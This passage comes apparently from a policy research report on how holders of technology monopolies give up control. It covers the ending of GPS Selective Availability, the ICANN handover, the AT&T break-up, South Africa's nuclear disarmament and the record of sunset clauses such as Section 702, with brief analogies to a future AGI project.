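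### What Clinton's advisers told him

The yearly review started the process that ended Selective Availability. In the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), Assistant Secretary of Defense Arthur Money said he had asked the Joint Staff in December 1998 to plan for the end of the feature, so a recommendation would be ready for the first annual report, due in October 2000. Working groups from the armed services and the intelligence agencies spent fourteen months on the task, and in February 2000 the Joint Staff recommended turning the feature off.

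A file of once-secret memos at the Clinton Library is the fullest evidence of the government's reasons. Defense Secretary William Cohen sent his recommendation on 26 April. The government has withheld nearly all of its text, but Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, and Neal Lane, the science adviser, quoted it in their own memo to Clinton two days later. Cohen had concluded that Selective Availability had "minimal military utility" and that the economic and international benefits of a better civilian signal far outweighed it. He thought adversaries were unlikely to exploit GPS, and the Pentagon could block the signals region by region if an unexpected threat appeared.

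Two staff members were slightly more cautious in a memo, warning that the decision was "not risk-free". But they reported that the expected enemy weapons using GPS for targeting had not appeared. All the agencies involved supported the change.

The advisers cut a passage from one of the drafts in the file before the memo reached Clinton. It said that correction services already gave very precise positions and were difficult to counter. This was awkward for officials to tell a president because it meant that the feature had partly stopped working.

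Berger and Lane recommended better access to GPS partly to discourage European governments from building Galileo, a satellite navigation system then under consideration. They wrote that a decision now might influence the Europeans, and added, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development."

Clinton's order, signed on 28 April, told the Pentagon to set Selective Availability to zero on every satellite early on 2 May, Greenwich time, and to keep the protection against fake signals running. It also barred the Pentagon from doing anything that would prevent Selective Availability "from being reactivated in the future". The advisers explained that removing the feature would be costly and that it might help against a sudden, unforeseen threat. An earlier draft had suggested using it whenever national interests were threatened. The final memo described a considerably narrower use, but the order itself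 put no limit on when a president could turn the feature back on.

Officials gave the public a simpler account. In its talking points, the government said it did not intend ever to use the feature on the civilian signal again, but did not mention the order to preserve it. At the briefing on 1 May, a reporter asked whether foreign competitors had prompted the decision. James Baker, who ran the government's ocean and weather agency, replied that other countries' systems were "not really a driver". He may not have seen the secret memo. Lane, who had signed it three days earlier, was also taking questions and did not correct him.

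Still, Galileo was probably not the main reason. The memo mentions it only after the military assessment and the civilian benefits, and says only that a decision "may be useful" in relation to Galileo. Aviation Today reported other theories about the timing, including that it was linked to a radio-frequency conference opening in Istanbul the following week or to Vice President Gore's election campaign. Money denied that the conference was a motive. He insisted that the timing had depended on when the military could deny GPS to an enemy by other means, and that the final convincing test had taken place around February.

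The commercial case was strong too. *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), a White House fact sheet, counted more than 4 million users and projected that the $8 billion market would double within three years. American companies led that market, and more accurate receivers would be easier to sell. The change needed only a software command. Ramon Lopez of the magazine *Flight International* reported that tests from a moving vehicle in south-east England soon after the change gave positions accurate to 13.8 metres on average.

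### From switched off to designed out

In May 2000 the government stopped using a power that it could have started using again within hours. By this report's definition of relinquishing control, it had not yet given anything up.

The United States kept the feature that degraded civilian GPS signals turned off even when it might have wanted to use it. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the board that managed GPS announced that the policy had not changed. At the start of the Iraq War in March 2003, the government promised to keep GPS available to civilians outside the area of fighting. It gave up fairly little by doing so, because degrading the signal worldwide would have hurt American users, and the military by then had a more precise way to restrict access.

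The United States kept the option of turning Selective Availability back on, which created problems for manufacturers. Aviation Today reported industry complaints that aircraft navigation systems would still need complicated software to handle the deliberate errors, and that companies would struggle to test that software when no satellite was broadcasting them.

In September 2007, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) announced that President George W. Bush had accepted the Pentagon's advice to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without Selective Availability. The Department of Defense acknowledged in *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) that this would not materially improve the system's performance. The purpose was to remove users' uncertainty.

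Building GPS III satellites without the equipment to degrade the civilian signal was a more believable commitment than anything said in 2000, because a president cannot switch on equipment that a satellite doesn't carry. But the United States has been losing the power to degrade the signal only gradually, as new satellites replace old ones. The first GPS III satellite wasn't launched until December 2018, and older satellites remain in service.

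### How little moved

| Power | What the United States gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the system | Nothing | The satellites and the ground network that controls them |
| Physically holding it | Nothing | Operation by the Air Force, and since 2019 by the Space Force |
| Deciding its use | Some influence, to its own civilian departments | The president's final say |
| Setting who has access | Worldwide degradation of the civilian signal, suspended in 2000 and left out of satellites ordered after 2007 | The encrypted military signal and the ability to block civilian signals in a region |
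| Stopping others from building it | Nothing, because it had no legal power to do so | Diplomatic pressure and the appeal of a free service |

The United States changed only outsiders' access to GPS, and it replaced one way of limiting that access with another. Selective Availability degraded the signal worldwide but still gave an enemy a position accurate to 100 metres. Regional blocking can leave an enemy with no usable signal while people elsewhere navigate normally. Money gave the example of people in Berlin and Athens during a war in the Balkans. Civilians inside a blocked area could be worse off than under the old system. Money would not tell reporters how the blocking worked or how large an area it could cover, though Lopez described it as precision jamming.

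The United States never had a complete monopoly on satellite navigation. The Soviet Union began launching a similar system, GLONASS, in 1982, but Russia could not afford to replace its short-lived satellites, and by 2003 fewer than half the planned number were working. In 2000, GPS was the only practical choice for most civilians.

### Europe builds Galileo anyway

The United States failed to discourage Europe from building Galileo, though its hope of doing so looked reasonable for a while because European governments were divided over the cost. Dombey (2001) reported in the Financial Times that on 7 December 2001 six countries, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, decided to oppose releasing €450 million for Galileo's development.

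Washington also pressed Europe directly. On 1 December Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, had warned European defence ministers in a letter obtained by AFP (2001) that Galileo's signals might overlap with a new American military signal and cause trouble for NATO operations. According to Lindström and Gasparini, he recommended that Europe not deploy the system. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* describes the anger in Brussels over American lobbying and quotes the French president, Jacques Chirac, warning of "vassal status" if Europe abandoned such projects. European transport ministers approved Galileo's funding in March 2002, less than two years after Clinton's announcement.

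A more accurate American signal addressed only one of the Europeans' complaints. The European Commission also objected to poor coverage in the far north and to the risk that GPS might fail or be turned off. Lindström and Gasparini cite an estimate that an outage would cost European economies between €130 million and €500 million a day. They thought the United States was unlikely to cause one deliberately, since its own economy would suffer too. They also thought that planned improvements to GPS, together with a revived GLONASS, should technically be enough for Europe's civilian needs. In their view, the case for Galileo rested mainly on jobs, industry and political independence. A better free signal could not provide these, just as NASA's offer of launches on its own terms had not stopped Europe from wanting its own rocket.

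The two sides then argued about jamming. The Europeans planned to give an encrypted signal for government users the same frequencies and technical design as the new American military signal. The Americans could not then have jammed Galileo's signal in a war without seriously degrading their own. The Commission disliked the main alternative because it would have let Washington jam European government users whenever it chose. Washington had failed to prevent a rival system, but in June 2004 it agreed with the European Union on designs that kept the two signals apart, which protected its ability to deny Galileo to an enemy.

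Russia restored GLONASS to full strength by the end of 2011. Galileo began providing services in December 2016, eight years later than planned, and China completed worldwide coverage with its own system, BeiDou, in 2020. Most new phones can now combine signals from these three systems and GPS.

Foreign satellite systems have greatly weakened the United States' ability to use access to GPS as leverage. If Washington degraded the civilian GPS signal worldwide in 2026, many foreign users could switch to those systems. Equipment that depends on GPS alone would suffer most, and the United States has a great deal of it, including receivers in aircraft. The United States can still jam satellite navigation in a particular area, but so can other armed forces, and Russian jamming has repeatedly disrupted flights around the Baltic. Foreign governments built their alternatives after the United States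 had already improved the free service, and GPS itself remains under American control.

Berger and Lane's memo suggests a reason to be wary of generous access to an AGI project's technology. The project might offer other countries cheap and excellent AI partly so that they would not build their own, which could prolong the monopoly while looking like a step towards ending it. With GPS, this did not work on governments that cared about being cut off, but it might work better on governments that could not afford an alternative.

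### Why it happened six years early

Officials presented the decision as a promise kept ahead of schedule. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, recalled that he had "committed" the United States to ending the feature by 2006. The directive had stated only an intention. Clinton had already decided to end the feature when he called that intention a commitment, so the stronger word placed no further obligation on him.

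The memos better fit the less flattering explanation that the government gave up a power it hardly needed any more. Correction services had undone much of the feature's effect, the weapons it was meant to hinder had not appeared, and regional blocking did the same job with less harm to friendly users. The feature was not quite worthless in 2000, since officials still saw some risk in switching it off and would not do so until they had tested the replacement. Even after switching it off, the government kept it in reserve for another seven years.

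The 1996 promise probably still mattered. Under it, the armed forces had to prepare to operate without Selective Availability, and Congress had separately demanded a plan for its replacement. Aviation Today reports that many observers had expected the feature to end in 2003 or 2004. Without a review due in 2000, the Joint Staff might well have had no reason to study the question in 1998, and a feature of little use could have stayed on for years through inertia.

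The 2006 end date was never tested. A test would have required a president who still believed in 2006 that Selective Availability gave American forces an important advantage, but who switched it off anyway because of a ten-year-old statement of intent. The yearly review only required officials to justify a power they already held, and it worked the first time because they no longer had much of a justification.

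## Do cases beyond these four tell a different story?

The atomic program, the Baruch Plan, Intelsat and GPS all involve the US government, so they may be a biased sample. Three other cases differ from them in kind, though only one, South Africa, comes from outside the United States. When the US government stopped overseeing the internet's naming system, it published its conditions in advance and handed control to a non-governmental body. The telephone company AT&T was broken up because a stronger party forced it to give up its monopoly. South Africa destroyed its nuclear weapons instead of transferring them to anyone.

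### Who approved changes to the internet's master list

Computers find each other on the internet by number, and the domain name system translates names such as example.org into those numbers. The root zone file, at the top of this system, lists every ending, such as .org or .de, and the servers responsible for it. If a country's ending disappeared from the list, websites using it would soon become hard to reach by name.

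The internet grew out of research that the US Defense Department funded. In 1998 members of the internet industry and its technical community formed the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, to manage the naming system. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, kept the power to choose who ran the system's central registers, and gave ICANN that job under contract. The NTIA also had to approve each change to the root zone file before Verisign, the American company that maintains the file, could make it.

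According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, NTIA never refused a change. In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom*, the agency's head, Strickling (2016), called its role largely clerical because it only confirmed that ICANN had followed the agreed procedures. He had reason to downplay the role, since senators were accusing the government of giving away the internet.

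Mueller (2015), a scholar of internet governance who took part in many of these debates, thinks NTIA's real leverage was the contract, because it could have given the work to someone else if ICANN had gone badly wrong. NTIA showed that this could happen in March 2012, when it cancelled the competition for a new contract, saying that no bid met its requirements. ICANN had to bid again and won that July.

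The U.S. government could also influence ICANN without formally refusing anything. In August 2005, after thousands of people complained about .xxx, a proposed domain ending for pornography sites, a Commerce Department official wrote to ICANN asking it to delay the proposal. ICANN rejected it the next year and approved it only in 2011, though the letter was not the only objection.

### Why a two-year role lasted eighteen

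President Clinton told the Commerce Department in July 1997 to privatise the internet's domain name system, and NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998) set out the policy. InternetNews' *U.S. to Hand Domain System Reins Over to Private Body* reported at the time that the government planned to phase out its involvement by 30 September 2000, but the government did not leave until 2016.

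According to Mueller, the government stayed involved at first partly to counterbalance the company that is now Verisign, which was then the only commercial registry for domain endings such as .com and had strong lobbying connections in Washington. Later it stayed because few people trusted ICANN. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, Mueller recalls that the Commerce Department wanted ICANN's members to help elect its board. ICANN delayed the elections, isolated the critics who won seats, and then abolished elections. The government's doubts seem to have been honest, but waiting for a fit successor can delay a handover for a very long time.

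Other governments objected that the United States oversaw ICANN, which was supposed to be free of government control. They raised this objection during a United Nations summit process between 2002 and 2005. At a 2012 conference in Dubai, 89 countries backed a larger role in internet matters for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (Drazek, Carter and colleagues, 2022) points out that the surveillance increased mistrust of the American role even though it had nothing to do with ICANN. That October the internet's main technical organisations called for faster globalisation of ICANN.

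None of these critics could force the United States to leave. But American diplomats were arguing against government control of the internet while their own government had a special power over it, and giving up that power strengthened their argument. By Strickling's count, almost 30 of the 89 countries later supported the handover plan.

### How ICANN had to change first

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role and asked ICANN to organise a proposal. The proposal needed broad support from the internet community. It had to strengthen the existing model of governance shared by companies, engineers, civil society and governments, keep the naming system secure and stable, satisfy its customers, and keep the internet open. NTIA would reject any proposal that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation.

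An outsider could easily check only the last of these conditions. The others were loose, and NTIA would judge for itself whether a plan met them, much as Congress had reserved for itself the judgement about atomic safeguards in 1946. In August 2015 GAO, the congressional auditor, found that NTIA had no formal framework for evaluating a plan. NTIA then adopted a standard framework and commissioned an independent review from Harvard's Berkman Center.

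The condition that changed ICANN most came from its own community. At a meeting in London in June 2014, groups that had never issued a joint statement demanded a way to hold the board accountable once NTIA's oversight ended. NTIA agreed that the handover could not happen until ICANN dealt with this. Because ICANN wanted independence, this gave its critics leverage they had lacked.

Hundreds of people spent two years and more than 26,000 working hours on the plan. They created the Empowered Community, a legal body under California law through which five groups within ICANN can act together. It can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws, and remove one director or the whole board. NTIA never had these powers, so on paper ICANN gained a stricter overseer than the one it lost. The plan also moved management of the central registers to a separate subsidiary and created a process for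 taking that work away from it, which gave others a version of the leverage NTIA had held.

The planners checked the design against more than thirty imagined crises, including bankruptcy and capture by a single faction. ICANN and Verisign also ran the new approval system alongside the old one for 90 days to confirm that both produced identical files.

The planners left some reforms until after the handover. In 2022 Drazek and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the transition, were generally pleased with it but urged ICANN to fulfill its remaining commitments. The community had lost its best means of pressure when the contract ended, which suggests that anyone who wants reforms from a successor should get them completed before the old holder leaves.

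### Opposition in Congress and the courts

No law had given NTIA its role, but Congress controlled the agency's budget. Spending laws for the 2015 and 2016 fiscal years barred NTIA from using the money to give up the role, and in August 2015 NTIA extended ICANN's contract by a year. The second ban, by its own terms, ended with the fiscal year on 30 September 2016, when the extended contract also expired.

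In June 2015 the House of Representatives voted 378 to 25 to give Congress thirty legislative days to review the final plan before any handover, but the bill never became law. Senator Ted Cruz proposed requiring a new act of Congress for the handover. In a letter his office published in *We Must Protect Internet Freedom* (2016), he and two other senators argued that the plan increased the influence of governments, which it was supposed to prevent.

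Mueller supported the handover but shared a version of this worry. He thought the threat to watch was the governments' advisory committee inside ICANN, which had become steadily more powerful, rather than Russia, China or the United Nations. The committee had helped block Amazon's application for .amazon, although by his account the company had followed all the rules. The final plan let ICANN's board reject the committee's advice by a 60 percent vote. It also barred the committee from taking part when the Empowered Community decided whether to challenge a board action based on that advice.

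A House committee tried to extend the funding ban for another year, and Cruz wanted the same ban in the stopgap spending law of late September, but Congress left it out. Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas then sued, arguing that the handover illegally transferred government property and needed the approval of Congress (UPI 2016). GAO had concluded on 12 September that the root zone file was unlikely to be government property.

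On 30 September, Judge George Hanks refused to stop the handover. Domain Name Wire quotes his finding that lawyers' statements about what "might" or "could" happen were not enough. He added that any past harm by ICANN had happened under the oversight the states wanted to keep. The contract expired at midnight, and *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (Strickling, 2016) confirmed this. The internet continued to work as before.

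The handover's supporters had an advantage because the contract would lapse without a vote, while opponents needed Congress or a court to act in time. Congress could have delayed the handover for another year by adding one more sentence to a spending law.

### Was this a hard test?

The United States gave up its power to approve changes to the master list and to choose who maintained the central registers. Both powers went to a private organisation that answers to its own community. The government acted because of foreign criticism and diplomatic self-interest, and no rival or court forced it to.

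The U.S. government could not easily take those powers back, although officials considered trying. In August 2017 letters, David Redl, President Trump's nominee to run NTIA, promised to recommend a panel of experts on "unwinding the transition". Murphy (2018), in *Is the Trump administration really trying to reverse the IANA transition*, wondered whether Redl meant it or only wanted Cruz to stop blocking his confirmation. Brookings' *U.S. government should not reverse course on internet governance transition* reports that Redl had earlier said it was very difficult to "put the genie back in the bottle".

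In June 2018, NTIA formally asked the public whether to undo the handover (Murphy, 2018, *US asks if it should take back control over ICANN*). Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, replied that undoing it would face substantial legal barriers and damage American interests. The government did not go ahead. Work on the latest recommendations from one of the new oversight reviews was continuing in 2026, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*.

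The US government also kept a good deal of control. ICANN promised not to reassign .mil or .gov without NTIA's written approval. ICANN and Verisign are American corporations, so Congress can still pass laws that bind them.

This was a fairly easy test of whether a government will give up power. The master list has authority only because network operators around the world choose to use it. If the United States had deleted a hostile country's domain ending, operators elsewhere could have switched to a copy of the list that still included it, and the government might have lost its special position for good. The power brought in no money and had little military use. As with GPS, the government gave up a power it could hardly use without hurting its own interests, although this time it faced much stronger opposition at home.

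### The break-up of AT&T

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system under government regulation. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate it from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Defense Department urged prosecutors to postpone the case because AT&T was doing important military work and managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory.

A 1956 court decree settled the case against AT&T on mild terms. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly free of charge. It also had to stay out of most unregulated businesses, including computers. The decree let electronics companies use AT&T's patents but did not end its telephone monopoly. Rival makers of telephone equipment gained little, because AT&T's local companies still bought nearly everything from Western Electric.

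The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. By then MCI, a competing long-distance company, was complaining that AT&T obstructed its connections to local networks. The Pentagon again objected to a break-up. In September 1981 Judge Harold Greene refused to dismiss the case and indicated that the government's evidence was strong. AT&T settled four months later, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies.

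AT&T lost the local networks, and with them the means to obstruct long-distance rivals. The networks passed to seven regional companies, whose shares went to AT&T's own shareholders. Each company kept a near-monopoly on local service in its area. AT&T settled because a court could have imposed something worse, but it bargained over the terms. It kept Western Electric, its research laboratories and its long-distance business, and won permission to sell computers.

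AT&T's former subsidiaries later put much of the old company back together with regulators' approval, though AT&T could not have undone the break-up by itself. One of them bought AT&T in 2005, took its name, and bought another regional company the following year. The monopoly did not return, because customers could by then choose mobile phones and cable companies instead.

### South Africa destroys its bombs

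South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. It was the only nuclear-armed country in Africa, but it did not have a world monopoly. De Klerk ordered the program's end within months. Technicians dismantled the bombs, melted down their uranium and destroyed the design documents. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

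South Africa destroyed its weapons without transferring them to anyone and, through the treaty, gave up the right to build more. No foreign power forced the decision, but the bombs had lost much of their purpose as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended, and the government wanted to escape its international isolation. Many observers also suspect that white leaders did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the bombs. If so, they destroyed them partly because they expected to lose power and distrusted their likely successors. The leaders of an AGI project might face a similar choice between deleting a system and handing it over.

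A later South African government could have rebuilt the bombs, but doing so would have been slow and seriously damaging politically. The country kept its highly enriched uranium under international inspection, and its scientists still had their knowledge. Inspectors spent about two years checking the uranium against the production plant's operating records, but they could not be as sure that no copy of the design documents survived.

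### The cases nobody sees

These cases, like the first four, are in the sample because something happened that people wrote about. Well-known cases of giving up control are easy to find, which can make it look more common than it is. A government that quietly keeps a monopoly may leave no public record. By the mid-1970s, for example, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ had worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which now helps protect online payments. A list of technology monopolies compiled in 1975 would have missed this, because GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, long after American academics had independently discovered the same methods and published them.

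Governments' quiet restraint is just as hard to see, and overlooking it makes them appear greedier for power than they are. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. Some such projects were unworkable, as people tend to assume of them all, but cost, bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments or fear of the risks stopped others.

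Restraint is also different from relinquishing control. A government that never builds a weapon has none to hand over, and it may have wanted the weapon less than the governments that built it did.

No systematic count of technology monopolies and how they ended seems to exist. Researchers have begun a long list of technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned, but because it includes only cases of restraint, it cannot show how often restraint happens. A proper count would require selecting the monopolies before looking at how they ended, and it would still miss the secret ones. The cases here can therefore show how holders came to give up control, but not how likely the next holder is to do so.

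Nuclear weapons are a related case that can be roughly counted. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Ten countries are generally believed to have built their own bombs, and only South Africa later gave up its entire arsenal. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons, but they had inherited them from the Soviet Union, and Moscow had kept control of their use.

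On these figures, countries often stopped before building their first bomb but rarely disarmed afterwards. A weapon may be harder to give up once a country has it, because armies and budgets grow around it. But many of the countries that stopped early had a powerful ally that protected or pressured them, so they may have needed the bomb less.

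## Do deadlines and sunset clauses bind the people who write them?

The GPS deadline of 2006 was only a stated intention, and Intelsat's members had to renegotiate but did not have to agree, so neither case shows much about what happens when a binding expiry date arrives. Researchers have studied that question for government agencies, American states have set expiry dates for thousands of boards and offices, and Congress has written them into several important laws. Expiry rules sometimes end things, but they end offices far more often than powers, and they work worst when the holder of a power can renew it alone.

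### How often government agencies die

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count of agency closures in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed 175 agencies that existed inside federal executive departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Only 27, or 15 percent, had gone.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found nearly the opposite. He followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 had ended by the last day of 1997. His article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his work.

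Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. He compared those that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed every agency founded and closed between those years. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be easier to close. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, add that his list leaned towards the core functions of the state, which governments seldom drop.

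The rest comes from differing definitions of termination. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. Kaufman was more inclined to treat a changed agency as the same organization. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve later studies and found that their definitions differed too much to combine the results. One of those studies counted 109 terminations among 153 organizations within 23 years.

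Kaufman's view is probably closer to the truth about whether governments give up control, even though Lewis has the better data. Under Lewis's rules, the Atomic Energy Commission presumably ended in the 1970s, yet the government kept all five powers over nuclear technology. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely abandons a function once it has taken it on. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board in the Department of Transportation to do the commission's remaining work. Libgober (2020), in *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability*, used federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to follow people whose agencies Congress had abolished for serving special interests, and found that most kept government jobs at much the same pay.

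Lewis's results suggest that giving an agency an end date at the start makes it more likely to end. He estimated each agency's hazard rate, its chance of ending in a given year if it had lasted until then. Agencies designed as temporary had a rate about 3.7 times that of others (his coefficient is 1.30, and e^1.30 ≈ 3.7). But many of these agencies had a job with a natural end, so nobody had much reason to keep them. The Resolution Trust Corporation, for example, sold off the assets of failed savings banks.

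Boin and colleagues studied 63 bodies that the Roosevelt administration set up between 1933 and 1936. The eleven with a sunset clause lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 years for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. But eleven cases are too few to show that sunset clauses have no effect. The estimates are consistent with anything from a slightly lower risk of termination than bodies without a clause to about four times the risk, a range that includes Lewis's figure.

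Still, an average of more than twenty years is a long life for organizations with an official cutoff. Boin and colleagues offer three guesses about why. Critics may leave a body alone because they expect it to disappear. Its staff have a strong incentive to make themselves indispensable before the date arrives. The clause may also have served mainly to calm opponents when the body was founded. All three guesses would apply rather well to a temporary AGI monopoly.

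### What happened when states put their agencies on a timer

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Under such a law, officials review an agency's work on a fixed schedule, typically every four to twelve years, and the agency then expires unless the legislature votes to renew it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, 36 states had some version by 1982. Members of Congress introduced more than 70 sunset bills in the mid-1970s, but Congress never adopted a general system.

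| Source | Reviews | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 35 states, 1976 to 1981 | Nearly 1,500 | Not stated | Almost 20 percent |
| Eleven states, mostly 2005 to 2014 | 505 | 104 | 21 percent |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11 percent |
| Texas since 1977, abolished outright | 603 | 42 | 7 percent |
| Texas since 1977, abolished but functions moved or merged | 603 | 54 | 9 percent |

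The first row comes from *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens 1982), a report for Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted these laws. The next two rows come from *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015), and the Texas figures come from the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*.

The rate of one agency in five is less impressive than it looks because many of the agencies reviewed were minor or defunct. Ohio reviews a large number of small boards and ad hoc committees, which is why it doubles the average. In 1980, Mississippi's legislature scheduled sixteen agencies for review and discovered that only one was still functioning. Most states began with minor licensing boards. Stephens acknowledges that termination was never a real possibility for something like a public utility commission, and that reviewers could only assess how well the agency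 did its work.

A sunset clause can end an agency without reducing the state's powers. In 2025 the Texas legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass the bill that would have renewed it. A separate law gave the lottery to the state's licensing department, and Texans can still buy tickets.

The reviews did have other benefits. They led to changes at about a third of the agencies in the early survey, and in a third of the states, agencies had improved their operations before a review began. A threat of termination that nobody quite believes can still prompt an agency to act, much as the yearly GPS review made the Pentagon justify a feature it no longer needed.

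But legislators tired of the work. Half the states in Stephens's survey complained about the time it took. In 1977 the Alabama House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, too fast for much reflection. Lobbying was also a problem. When legislators rejected a reviewer's advice, the most common reason was pressure from a professional association, and a third of the states heard only from the licensed professions. *Sunset Commissions* (Center for Effective Government, 2006) reports that by 2001, 32 of 45 states that answered a survey had tried a sunset process and half of those had dropped it. South Carolina repealed its program in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost much more than they saved. A sunset law is an ordinary law, so the legislature it is supposed to discipline can repeal it.

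The federal Renegotiation Board is a more troubling case. From 1951 it recovered excess profits from defence contractors, and Congress had to reauthorize it frequently. The Board was weak for years. Libgober recounts that it began to improve in the mid-1970s after a stubborn new member exposed its failings, and defence lobbyists then lobbied against its renewal. Reauthorization failed in 1976, but Congress kept funding the Board until March 1979, so for more than two years it pursued contractors and even issued new rules on doubtful legal authority.

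Libgober thinks the Board may have ended partly because it was becoming effective, though its opponents argued that better purchasing rules had made it obsolete. If he is right, the expiry date helped contractors escape oversight. It therefore matters which parts of an AGI project a sunset clause covers, because a clause that removed the inspectors but let the project continue would be worse than no clause.

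### Two laws that Congress has to renew

Federal laws with expiry dates are a better test, since some cover powers and privileges that their holders badly want to keep. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry owes after an accident. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and in doing so they also collect many Americans' messages.

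| Law | Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | August 1967 | Extended it in 1965, to 1977 |
| | August 1977 | Extended it in 1975, to 1987 |
| | August 1987 | Let it lapse for a year, then extended it to 2002 |
| | August 2002 | Let it lapse for six months, then extended it to the end of 2003 |
| | December 2003 | Let it lapse until August 2005, then extended it to the end of 2025 |
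| | December 2025 | Extended it in March 2024, to the end of 2065 |
| Section 702 | December 2012 | Extended it with a day to spare, to the end of 2017 |
| | December 2017 | Extended it for a few weeks, then to the end of 2023 |
| | December 2023 | Extended it to April 2024, then to April 2026 |
| | April 2026 | Extended it to 12 June 2026 |
| | June 2026 | Let it lapse |

The dates for Price-Anderson are those for commercial reactors. Contractors at the government's own nuclear sites had a slightly different schedule after 2002.

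Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act as temporary help for a new nuclear industry. Insurers had no experience of reactor accidents in 1957 and would cover only $60 million per plant, so the government promised another $500 million and capped liability at the total. The arrangement was supposed to last ten years, long enough for the industry to build a safety record. The extensions have since grown from ten years to forty, and it will now last at least 108 years.

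If Congress does nothing, reactors that already have coverage keep it for life, and only new ones go without. No company was trying to build a new reactor during the lapses of 1987 and 2002 to 2005, so the lapses hurt nobody and there was no hurry to end them. They had too little effect to force a decision on whether the industry still needed the help.

Each renewal did improve the terms for taxpayers, though. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's money with a pool that reactor owners would have to fill after an accident, and in 1988 it made the pool much larger. The expiry date gave critics a chance to bargain over the privilege but never came close to ending it.

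Section 702 seemed likely to go the same way. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, usually late and after many complaints about the FBI searching the data for information about Americans. In 2024, however, House leaders had to cut the planned extension from five years to two to win over sceptical Republicans. That brought the next deadline forward to 2026, and this time there were not enough votes to renew it.

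The government valued this power highly and says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). Early in June, a procedural vote to extend it failed in the Senate, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House also failed to pass a short extension and left for a recess, and the authority expired the next night (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

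The vote on Section 702 turned partly on disputes other than privacy, so the expiry doesn't show that Congress decided the government should have less power. Privacy campaigners had opposed the program for years, and McKinney (2026) celebrated the expiry for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* But CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats refused an extension after President Trump picked Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026), published five days after the expiry, blames Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill he could not pass and warns that the lapse might be temporary.

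Letting this authority expire has a harsher effect than letting Price-Anderson expire, but the surveillance does not stop immediately. A special court approves it for up to a year at a time, and under the 2008 law an approval already in force continues after the authority expires. The agencies also keep their equipment, staff and collected data. They first lose the ability to get new approvals. This matters because private companies hold much of the data and have less reason to cooperate once the law no longer plainly compels them.

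An earlier surveillance power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, ended in a similar way. The National Security Agency had once used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. It lapsed in March 2020 during a dispute between the two houses and the President, and Congress did not bring it back. Sunset clauses can therefore hold even on powers that governments care about, though in both cases this took a political fight in which nobody could gather enough votes for renewal.

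### The emergency power that presidents renew themselves

Congress reformed emergency powers in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act. A Senate committee had found that the country was still legally in four states of emergency, the oldest dating from 1933, which gave presidents access to hundreds of special powers. The act ended most of the powers that rested on those declarations, with two years' notice, and set rules for new declarations.

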